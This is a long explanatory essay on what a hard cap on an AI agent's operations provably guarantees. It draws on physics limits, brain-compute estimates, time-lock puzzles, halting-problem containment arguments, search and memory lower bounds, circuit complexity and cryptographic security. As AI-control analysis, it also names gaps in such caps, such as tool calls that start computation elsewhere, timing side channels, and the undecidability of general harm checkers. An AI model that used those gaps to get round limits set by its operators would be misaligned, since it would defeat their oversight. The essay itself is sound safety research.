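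This loophole remains mostly theoretical. Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also moves charge around without wasting it, which usually means working slowly. Lloyd also points out that removing each erroneous bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. Engineers have nonetheless used reversible logic to build electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, and a guarantee for every future machine can't assume that these circuits won't improve.

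### How fast can matter compute?

Energy also limits speed, even for reversible machines. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin asked how soon a physical system can reach a state that is perfectly distinguishable from its starting state, as a bit must when it flips from 0 to 1.

In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a combination of parts with different energies. Each part behaves like the hand of a clock, and turns faster the more energy it has. After a time t, the hand with energy E_n has turned through an angle x_n = 2πE_n t/h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one only when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. The averages of cos x_n and sin x_n must then both be zero. For any angle x of zero or more,

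> cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging both sides over all the hands gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. So t is at least h/4E, and the system can make at most 4E/h such changes per second. A system can reach that rate by flipping back and forth between two states, but it can go through a long series of new states only half as fast. Margolus and Levitin therefore conclude that one extra joule can speed up a computer by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

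Lloyd applied the faster rate to a one-kilogram computer that uses its entire mass as energy for computing. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This machine would use up the agent's budget in about 2 × 10^-26 seconds. Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the total rate, because each one slows down in proportion. The computer's memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and even with only one error in 10^10 operations, correcting the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun puts out. For ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atom, Lloyd estimates only 10^40 operations per second.

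Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, of about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. This is a quarter of Lloyd's figure, and Bremermann derived it differently. Lloyd reports that critics of the derivation accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and of overlooking cases where several states share the same energy. The relation means that a system whose energy has only a small spread needs a long time to change into a distinguishable state, but people had often taken it to mean that a precise measurement of energy needs a long time.

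The newer limit also has a gap. Its proof counts distinguishable states, and Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that these need not match the steps of a program. Jordan's theoretical quantum computer is always spread over many stages of its calculation at once, like a broad wave moving along the program. From beginning to end, it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many steps the program has. For a given energy, it performs more steps per second when the program is longer. It needs at least one quantum bit for each step, so a program of 10^25 steps would need an impractical 10^25 quantum bits or more. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals travel.

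A review from the same year, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), repeats this correction. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still presents the limit on operations as a direct consequence of the theorem. Nobody disputes the theorem, but anyone who uses it in a safety case has to state the extra assumptions.

Even if those assumptions hold, the limit is useless as a cap. To hold an agent to 10^18 operations per second, the speed of its 1,000 H100s, an operator would have to limit the energy it computes with to about 3 × 10^-16 joules, an amount that a single X-ray photon can carry.

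### The brain as a lower mark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level reasoning can't require much more power than that. An energy limit of 29 kilojoules, which would hold every bit-erasing machine to 10^25 operations, is enough to power a brain for 24 minutes. The 2.8 gigawatt-hours that the agent needs on present chips would power one for 16,000 years.

Converting a brain's activity into a number of operations is much harder. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. Estimates based on simulating the brain's mechanisms mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17, and he considers it unlikely that matching the brain takes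 more than 10^21. One of his arguments for an upper limit uses Landauer's principle, which implies that at body temperature the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

| Assumed FLOP per second to match a brain | Operations in an eight-hour day | How long 10^25 operations last |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^17 | about 32,000 years |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^19 | about 320 years |
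| 10^17 | 3 × 10^21 | about 3 years |
| 10^21 | 3 × 10^25 | under 3 hours |

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain, the agent's budget would cover several working lifetimes of human thought. A cap that ruled out even one working day of thought would have to be below about 3 × 10^19 operations, or below 3 × 10^17 if the low end of his range is right. Training caps look tighter by the same measure. Thirty years of life come to just under 10^24 operations, the ceiling that MIRI's team proposes for new training runs, although a newborn brain also starts with what evolution has built into it.

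These numbers can show that a cap is too high to exclude human-level reasoning, but a lower cap might still allow it. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough with the right software, though perhaps nobody knows how to write it. The brain is only one design, and a better one might need fewer operations. A cap of 3 × 10^17 operations would still give the model with 10^11 active parameters about 1.4 million tokens, enough for a lot of useful work.

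### A 35-year puzzle that took 20

A time limit alone doesn't restrict parallel work. With a million H100s instead of 1,000, the agent would use up its budget in under three hours. It does restrict sequential work, where each step needs the result of the one before. If every step has to send a signal across ten centimetres, the speed of light allows about three billion steps per second, no matter how many chips take part. Smaller hardware can go faster, so the number of steps in an hour still depends on the machine.

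A puzzle set in 1999 shows how hard this is to predict. The cryptographer Ron Rivest created it for the 35th anniversary of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he meant it to take 35 years to solve. The solution would open a time capsule. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes the design. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. After roughly 80 trillion squarings, the result unlocks a short message.

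A small example shows why the puzzle is slow to solve but quick to set. With n = 33, squaring 2 five times and keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Rivest could skip the squarings because he knew the two primes whose product is n. For 33, these are 3 and 11, and (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, and Euler's theorem lets anyone who knows the 20 replace 32 with its remainder after division by 20, which is 12. Dividing 2^12 by 33 also leaves 4. For 80 trillion squarings, the shortcut reduces the work to a few thousand multiplications. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers barely help.

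Rivest recalls in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that, to set the puzzle's length, he assumed a speed of 3,000 squarings per second in 1999. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken over 800 years. He expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which implies about 66,000 squarings per second by 2019.

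Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest gives his computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* rounds it to three and a half years. Either way, he averaged more than 700,000 squarings per second on an ordinary Intel processor, over ten times the forecast for 2019. According to Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, he used a single core and replaced Rivest's Java code with a faster arithmetic library. A second team used a programmable chip and a squaring method designed to cut the delay between steps. It finished on 10 May after two months, at about 15 million squarings per second.

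Both solvers still had to do all 80 trillion squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that this part of the challenge "remains unbroken", but that each squaring took far fewer resources than he had predicted. That all the squarings are necessary is a conjecture, though it has held up well. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for people without the primes, and anyone who factored n would have one. The 35-year estimate depended on a forecast about hardware and software that failed within 20 years. An operator who gives an agent one day for a sequential task depends on the same kind of forecast.

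In 2019, Rivest set a successor puzzle that requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as its predecessor. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), its number n is 3,072 bits long, up from about 2,048. At 15 million squarings per second, the puzzle would take around 150 years, even if the longer numbers didn't slow each step. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives its expected life as "(at least) 15" years.

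## What does a cap guarantee about every program?

Suppose an operator has a reliable meter, which counts every operation and stops the agent after B of them. Suppose also that one operation can read at most two numbers and write at most one, that each number has at most 64 bits, and that the program has no other way to read or write. Four things are then true of every program, on any hardware:

- It halts, because after B operations it has none left.
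- It reads at most 128B bits and writes at most 64B bits, because no operation reads more than 128 bits or writes more than 64.
- It uses at most 3B memory cells, because to use a cell it must read or write it.
- It makes at most B tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a search engine or a payment system), because each call takes at least one operation to send.

With a cap of 10^25, most of these limits are too loose to matter. The agent could write enough data to fill 80 trillion one-terabyte drives. If it runs on the model with 10^11 active parameters and writes each tool call in 50 tokens, it could make about a trillion calls. An operator who wants it to send no more than a thousand emails should limit emails directly.

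A cap guarantees that the program halts, but not that everything the program started will stop too. A single tool call could start a computation of 10^30 operations on someone else's computers, or place an order that arrives after the agent has stopped.

To guarantee that an agent stops, a single cap also has to cover the whole system. As Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, language models already stop after a fixed number of tokens, in case they never produce the token that ends an answer. But an agent usually calls the model repeatedly in a loop. Without a limit on the number of calls, it may run forever even though each call ends.

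### The halting problem under a cap

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program always answers it correctly. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Turing's result to argue that it is impossible, even in principle, to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. Containment in the paper's sense requires a checker that correctly decides, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

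The proof shows that such a checker would solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T halts. A checker that was always right about harm could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which is impossible.

Under a cap, the new program gets at most B operations, so the checker can run it in isolation on a given input until it finishes or its operations run out. If the program hasn't done anything harmful by then, it never will on that input. Whether a capped program does harm on a given input is therefore decidable.

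The cap makes the biggest difference for small programs that run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only six working states that takes more than 10^36,534 steps to halt. They also mention about 40 five-state machines that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the last of the five-state cases in 2024, decades after people began working on them. With a cap of 10^25 steps, nobody needs such a proof, because none of these machines can run longer than that.

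In theory, it is possible to determine whether any program on a real computer halts, even without a cap, because the computer's memory is finite. A closed machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Nobody can wait that long, so Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of roughly 2^80 steps. The agent's budget of about 2^83 steps is eight times as large.

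Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that restricting the programs would not make containment possible. They expect a superintelligence to use a programming language that can express any algorithm, and to take the state of the world as its input. A cap still works with such a language, since a program in any language can run under a step counter. The input is a more serious problem, because an agent receives replies from people and other programs while it works, and an examiner doesn't have those replies in advance. The examiner can make up replies, but the test then covers only those. The examiner also needs a rule for recognising harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues take for granted in their proof.

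The examiner needs 2^n runs to cover every input of n bits. If a model's vocabulary has 131,072 (2^17) tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 17,000 bits, so there are about 10^5,117 possible prompts. The cap makes an otherwise impossible check possible in principle, but the check would take far too much computation. Melo and colleagues describe alignment in this situation as "decidable, though intractable", where alignment means that every output passes a given test.

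A general checker also cannot be both always right and much faster than running the program. Suppose someone builds one. An adversary can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". If the checker finishes well within the cap of B operations, the program has enough operations left to act, and the verdict is wrong. If the checker needs more than B, the program reaches its cap before it gets a verdict, so there is no contradiction. A checker that is right about every program capped at 10^25 operations must therefore sometimes use about 10^25 operations itself.

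*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* still relies on the halting problem, among other theorems, to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. For a capped system, the adversary's program supports the weaker claim that there is no quick way to learn what some programs will do.

A much easier safeguard is to check only the outputs the agent actually produces. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that runs the test on each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. The program must halt, because otherwise the filter might never receive an output to check. The filter also needs a good test, and they consider defining one the main difficulty. They also point out that halting doesn't make a system aligned.

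None of these theorems stops anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The containment argument appeared in a journal in 2021. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the argument leaves room for practical work on safety.

### Guessing a key

In black-box search, a program can only test candidates, and each test shows only whether that candidate is right. Suppose exactly one of N candidates is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. With q tests, the program's chance of finding it is at most q/N.

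The proof starts with a program that makes no random choices. Until it succeeds, every test gives the answer "no", so the list of candidates it will try is fixed before it starts. The right candidate is among those q with probability at most q/N. Running a program that does make random choices is equivalent to choosing at random among programs that don't, so its chance of success is an average of theirs and is also at most q/N. If the program may also guess an untested candidate at the end, the bound rises to (q + 1)/N.

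A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. With 10^25 tests, the agent has at most a one in 34 trillion chance of finding the key. This assumes that each test takes only one operation, and real tests take many more. Even if the cap were a thousand times higher, the chance would be at most one in 34 billion. A 64-bit key would give no protection, because the agent could try every possible value 500,000 times.

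The bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it applies to a real cipher only if the agent treats the cipher as a black box. An agent could instead read the cipher's published design and look for a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that good modern ciphers have no useful shortcuts, but nobody has proved it. The bound also requires all keys to be equally likely, which isn't true if someone bases their key on the name of a pet.

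Quantum computers do better because they can test a combination of all the candidates at once. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of reading out that candidate at the end. In Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, the right candidate's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each test raises it by about 2/√N. After q tests, the probability of success is about 4q²/N, as long as that is still small. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor, so the quantum bound is of order q²/N.

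Grover's algorithm almost certainly finds a 128-bit key after about 1.4 × 10^19 tests, well within a budget of 10^25. For a 256-bit key, 10^25 quantum tests succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10^-27. No quantum computer today can run nearly that many tests, but a guarantee about every machine has to use the quantum bound.

### One more bit per test

Suppose that each test also reveals whether the right number is higher or lower than the guess. The program can test the middle of the range, discard half of the candidates, and repeat. 128 tests are then always enough to identify a 128-bit number. Without the higher-or-lower hint, 10^25 tests would almost certainly fail.

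Leaks of this kind happen in practice. A carelessly written program might check a 16-byte key one byte at a time and stop at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first byte then takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the delay can find each byte in turn within 256 guesses, and the whole key within 4,096. The key still has 2^128 possible values, but a cap on tests no longer protects it.

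So the q/N bound holds only where a test reveals nothing beyond success or failure. Agents rarely work on problems like that. When the agent changes the order of two stops on a delivery route, it learns how much longer or shorter the route has become, which helps it choose the next change. (Some problems stay hard despite such structure, and they need lower bounds of their own.)

### No free lunch

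Informative scores don't help with every conceivable problem, though. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) represents a problem as a table that lists a score for every candidate. An algorithm looks up one score at a time and can use all the scores it has seen to choose the next candidate. The paper proves that, averaged over every possible table with equal weight, all algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. They therefore perform equally well on average by any measure based on those scores.

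Picking a table at random from all possible tables is the same as rolling a die for each entry, with one face for each possible score. Whichever new candidate the algorithm chooses, its score is a separate roll, so the earlier scores give no information about it.

For example, with three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible tables of scores. An algorithm that may look up two scores finds a 1 in exactly six of the eight, whatever rule it uses to choose. An algorithm that always moves towards higher scores also does no better on average than one that always moves towards lower scores, even if the goal is to find the highest score.

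Wolpert and Macready count only how many different candidates an algorithm looks up, not how long it takes to choose them. They also exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the score of a partial solution to rule out many complete ones. For example, if the first five stops already make a route longer than the best one found so far, the program can skip every route that starts that way.

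The theorem assumes that all tables are equally likely, which is far from true of the problems people care about. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that nearly all possible tables are lists of random numbers. It suggests instead treating the programs that could generate a table as equally likely, which gives much more weight to tables with some structure.

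Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if every reshuffling of a problem's scores among the candidates produces another problem in the set. Delivery-route problems don't meet this condition. Routes that differ only in the order of two neighbouring stops usually have similar lengths, and if we shuffled the lengths at random, no map would match them. Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that the classes of problems that matter in practice meet the condition.

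In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the equal weighting to work out where an algorithm's advantage comes from, and says it was never meant as a claim about the world. An algorithm's expected performance is its average performance across all problems, weighted by how likely each problem is. To do better than random search, it has to do well on the problems that are likely to occur. Structure in those problems helps only if the algorithm is built around that particular structure.

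Experience can't supply that knowledge without some assumption either. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, testing each method on data it hasn't seen and keeping the best. Wolpert compares this with keeping the worst. Under the conditions he sets out, the two policies do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems. No scientist would choose the worst method, because everyone assumes the world is regular enough for past success to be a guide.

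That assumption seems safe, so the theorem offers little reassurance to someone who runs a capped agent. It shows that if two agents each get 10^25 tests, any difference in their expected results comes from how well their methods suit the problems they face, which the cap doesn't limit. A trained model starts with a great deal of knowledge about the structure of real problems, acquired in training before its run-time budget began.

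### Limits on memory

For at least one learning problem, a limit on memory gives an unconditional guarantee, no matter how much the program computes between pieces of data. The program has to find a secret string of n random bits. It receives a stream of samples, each containing a random string of n bits and one extra bit. The extra bit is 0 if the number of positions where the secret and the random string both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, if the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, both have a 1 in two positions, the first and fourth, so the extra bit is 0.

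A program with enough memory can find the secret easily. Each sample is an equation about the secret, and slightly more than n samples are usually enough to solve for all n bits by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations. Storing the equations efficiently takes about n²/4 bits of memory. The program can instead try every possible secret in turn, which takes little more than n bits of memory but an exponential number of samples.

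*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proved that any program learning an n-bit secret with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs an exponential number of samples. For a secret of a million bits, that threshold is 5 gigabytes, while Gaussian elimination needs about 31 gigabytes.

The proof relies on the fact that a program with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. In the simplest case, each state records some equations that the secret must satisfy. For the program to reach a particular state that records n/5 independent equations, the next random string must fall within a small set about n/5 times. The chance of this each time is exponentially small in n, so the chance of ever reaching that state is about 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. If M is well below cn², the combined chance of reaching any of these states is also tiny. Most of Raz's proof shows that programs that use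 their memory in other ways can't do much better.

The guarantee depends on the program seeing each sample only once. Raz notes that known lower bounds on time under limited memory are much weaker for ordinary problems, where a program can reread its input at any time. Even a second pass over the samples weakens the guarantee that researchers can prove. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), an earlier result for programs that read the same stream twice applies only when memory is well below n^1.5 bits, and the minimum number of samples it guarantees a program will need grows like 2^√n. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can save samples to a disk outside its memory limit.

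Raz's theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give a specific number of samples for a secret of a given length. The theorem requires a tighter memory limit than the cap on operations provides. With 10^25 operations, the agent can use far more than 5 gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to limit memory separately.

Cryptographers have relied on limits to an attacker's memory since 1992, when Ueli Maurer introduced the bounded-storage model. A public source broadcasts more random bits than the attacker can store. Two people who share a short secret key use it to select a few of those bits, then encrypt their message with them. The attacker doesn't know which bits to keep, and adding memory after the broadcast doesn't help. The security doesn't depend on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

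In the earlier schemes, the time needed to encrypt a message grew at least in proportion to the attacker's memory. Raz uses the learning problem to build a scheme that takes less time for short messages. Two people share a secret key of n bits. For each bit of the message, they take a fresh random string, which may be public, and count the positions where both it and the key have a 1. If the count is odd, they flip the message bit. Even an attacker who knows which earlier bits they flipped has to solve the learning problem to predict the next flip. With less than n²/25 bits of memory, the attacker can't predict it noticeably better than by tossing a coin. To resist an attacker with a terabyte of memory, the key must be about 14 million bits long, or 1.8 megabytes, and encrypting each bit of the message takes about 14 million steps.

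## Which problems does a cap provably put out of reach?

The bounds on black-box search don't apply when a program can read the whole problem, as it can with a map, a chess position or a published cipher. But a proof from 1965 shows that every cap, however high, leaves some problems out of reach even for such programs.

### Doing the opposite

Take the following question, which we can ask about any program p:

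> When p runs on its own code, does it answer "no" within 10^25 operations?

Suppose a program q always answers this question correctly within 10^25 operations. If q answers "no" when given its own code, it has answered "no" within the limit, so the right answer was "yes". If it answers "yes", it hasn't answered "no", so the right answer was "no". Either way q is wrong, so no such program exists.

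A program with a larger budget can answer the question by simulating p one step at a time, counting the steps, and reporting what happened. Each simulated step takes several real ones, so a budget a hundred times larger would probably be enough.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code, where each cell holds the row program's answer when given the column's code. On the diagonal, each program is given its own code. The right answers to our question are the opposite of the answers on the diagonal, so they differ from every row in at least one cell.

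Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this idea to prove the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form, for Turing machines with several tapes and any reasonable functions f and g, it reads:

> If f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), then some problem is solvable in g(n) steps but not in f(n) steps.

Some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n² steps by any program. The proof constructs a problem that every program limited to f(n) steps gets wrong on some input. The solver for this problem imitates each limited program and gives the opposite answer, and it needs an extra factor of log f(n) in time to do the imitation. A constant factor wouldn't be enough, because of the linear speedup theorem. More complicated programs take longer to imitate, so on short inputs the imitation may not finish in time. The input contains the program's code, so the proof pads the code with blanks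 until the input is long enough. This shows that each program fails somewhere, but it doesn't give a single input size by which all of them have failed.

The theorem doesn't identify any useful problem as out of reach either. In *Beyond NP*, Fortnow (2005) calls the problems that Hartmanis and Stearns built "quite artificial", and an operator has little reason to care whether an agent can answer contrived questions about its own code.

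### Chess on a growing board

Researchers show that a natural problem is hard by proving that the artificial ones can be translated into it. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer did this first, in 1972, for a question about text patterns. Other researchers later did it for board games.

In generalised chess, the board has N × N squares and each side has one king and any number of other pieces. The problem is to tell whether White can force a win from a given position. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate any computation of exponential length, in polynomial time, into a position where White can force a win exactly when the computation answers "yes". The time hierarchy theorem shows that some of those computations have no fast shortcut. A fast method for generalised chess would provide one, so no such method exists. According to Fortnow, J. M. Robson proved the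 same for generalised checkers in 1984. Neither result depends on an unproven conjecture.

Both results concern boards of growing size. An ordinary 8 × 8 board has a fixed number of positions, so in principle a finite table could list the right move in each. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer announced that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. Chess has far too many positions for the agent to check with 10^25 operations, but nobody has proved that perfect play on the ordinary board requires checking them all.

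### Formulas of 610 symbols

One result gives both a number of operations and an input size small enough to matter. Stockmeyer included it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and it appeared in a journal in 2002 as Stockmeyer and Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*.

The logic deals with the whole numbers from 0 upwards and finite sets of them. A formula can compare two numbers, add a constant to a number, or state that a number belongs to a set. It can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not", and with ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Lowercase letters stand for numbers and capitals for sets. For example, ∀a∃b a<b is true because every number has a larger one, while ∃A∀a a∈A is false because no finite set contains every number. Logicians have known since about 1960 how to decide whether any such formula is true, given enough time.

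Stockmeyer and Meyer measured the work in gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides every formula of up to 610 symbols has more than 10^125 gates. They chose that figure because they estimated that the known universe has room for at most 10^125 protons.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

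1. There are 2^(2^430) functions that assign "yes" or "no" to every string of 430 bits. There are fewer circuits with 2^420 gates, so some of these functions have no circuit that small.
2. Put all the functions in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary, and let f be the earliest one with no circuit that small.
3. For any string x, write a formula that means "f assigns 'yes' to x". A finite set of numbers can encode a function, the wiring of a circuit, or a record of the circuit at work. The formula can therefore state that some function assigns "yes" to x, that no circuit of 2^420 gates computes it, and that every earlier function has such a circuit. This takes only 610 symbols.
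4. Suppose a small circuit could decide all these formulas. With another small circuit in front of it to turn x into its formula, it would compute f, which has no small circuit.

After allowing for the extra parts, the bound is 2^417 gates, or about 3 × 10^125. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen syllables.

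### Why the bound covers trained models

For inputs of a fixed length, we can unroll any program with a limited number of steps into a circuit. A neural network is already close to being a circuit, with its weights built in as constants. The theorem covers every circuit of a given size, however it was found, so training cannot produce an exception.

The circuit also has to include whatever the program has stored. Otherwise a program could keep a table of all the answers and look each one up in a few steps. Stockmeyer and Meyer chose circuits over Turing machine steps for this reason.

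Imitating one of the agent's operations can take many gates, so a cap of 10^25 operations is not a cap of 10^25 gates. Suppose the agent's weights and other data take up 10^30 bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. A circuit can imitate any single operation by scanning the entire memory, which takes fewer than 10^35 gates. The agent's whole run then fits into a circuit of 10^60 gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer's general lower bound implies that a circuit needs more than 10^60 gates to decide formulas of up to 544 symbols. The agent will therefore fail to give the right answer within its budget for at least one of these formulas.

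Random choices don't help much. A circuit that uses random bits and must be right with probability at least two thirds on every formula still needs more than 10^125 gates for formulas of 614 symbols. Stockmeyer and Meyer give no figure for quantum computers, though they expected a similar result for formulas with thousands of symbols.

The theorem implies that a circuit with fewer than 10^124 gates must get more than 10^121 formulas wrong, but that is a negligible share of all the formulas with 610 symbols. Stockmeyer and Meyer could not prove that any fixed percentage is hard. Engineers have used this logic since the 1990s to check hardware and software with a program called MONA, which works because many of the formulas they write are easy.

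### Most functions are hard

The first step of the proof uses a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon, who showed in 1949 that most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates. There are 2^(2^100) functions of 100 bits, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. In a circuit of 10^25 gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and has two inputs, so about 170 bits are enough to describe each gate, and fewer than 2 × 10^27 bits describe the whole circuit. Therefore, at most one function in 2^(10^30) has a circuit that small.

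Almost all of these functions are random lists of answers that nobody would want to compute. For functions that someone can write down and use, the known lower bounds are tiny. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, proved that one such function needs about 3.1 gates per input bit. The previous record was about 3.01, set in 2016, up from 3 in 1984. According to Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, Mishra and Santhanam have since raised the record to 3.5, though Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, credit them with 4. Even at 4 gates per bit, the bound doesn't exceed 10^25 gates until the input fills about 300 billion one-terabyte drives.

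These proofs use gate elimination. Fixing one input bit at 0 or 1 makes some gates unnecessary, because their output is now constant or copies another wire. If some choice of bit and value always removes at least three gates and leaves a similar function with one fewer input bit, then n rounds remove about 3n gates, so the circuit must have had at least that many. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), one formal version of the method can't prove any bound above 5n.

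The diagonal argument gives much larger bounds, but it works only for problems that can describe enormous computations in a few symbols. Chess on a large board and the logic of whole numbers can do this, but as far as anyone knows, a list of delivery stops can't.

### P, NP and a conjecture that may have fallen

Finding a short delivery route is one of many problems whose solutions are easy to check. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route shorter than 500 kilometres?" is in NP, because a program can quickly add up the distances along a proposed route.

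In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some problems in NP are at least as hard as all the others. The checking program for any problem in NP can be converted into a circuit that outputs 1 when a proposed solution is valid. Solving the problem then means determining whether some input makes the circuit output 1, so a polynomial-time method for answering that question would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. They include the route problem and 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each with three parts.

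The conjecture P ≠ NP implies that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method. Williams, in *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility*, explains why the diagonal argument can't prove the conjecture. That argument still works if every program gains an extra instruction that answers some fixed set of questions in one step. But P = NP holds with some such instructions and fails with others, so an argument that works with all of them can't prove either P = NP or P ≠ NP. For 3-SAT in one standard encoding, Yianni and Allahyar prove a lower bound of only about 2.4 gates per input bit.

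Even if P ≠ NP is true, it does not give a number of steps to compare with a cap. Theorists have mostly relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to estimate how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. It states that, for some constant δ above zero, 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a preprint that claims to refute this hypothesis (*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). If the number of conditions is at most a fixed multiple of n, the preprint's algorithm takes 2^O(n/√log n) steps, which grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ > 0. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lists a preprint by Anthropic's model Claude, dated the same day, that also claims a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. Chukhin and colleagues treat the hypothesis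 as refuted, but *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim as still under independent review.

If the claim holds up, conditional guarantees for many other problems also fail. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names several, including Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of people in a network, no two of whom know each other. The result would not contradict P ≠ NP, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

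None of this makes a capped agent more capable yet. *Limits and Constants* calculates that OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying all 2^n combinations only when the total number of variables and conditions has more than 300 million digits.

### Guarantees against capped attackers

Cryptographers need figures, and they have learned to state guarantees without waiting for proofs of hardness. A typical one has this form:

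> No attacker that performs at most t operations succeeds with a probability greater than ε.

This approach, called concrete security, dates from the 1990s. The usual definition adds the length of the attacker's program to t, so that a huge table of prepared results stored in the program counts toward t.

The guarantee rests on an assumption about a basic part of the system, such as a cipher, and a proof extends it to the whole system. Suppose a company encrypts a million customer files, each with its own random 128-bit key, and assume that no attack on the cipher works better than guessing keys. An agent limited to 10^25 operations then has at most a one in 34 trillion chance of opening a given file. Its chance of opening at least one of the million files is at most a million times that, or about one in 34 million.

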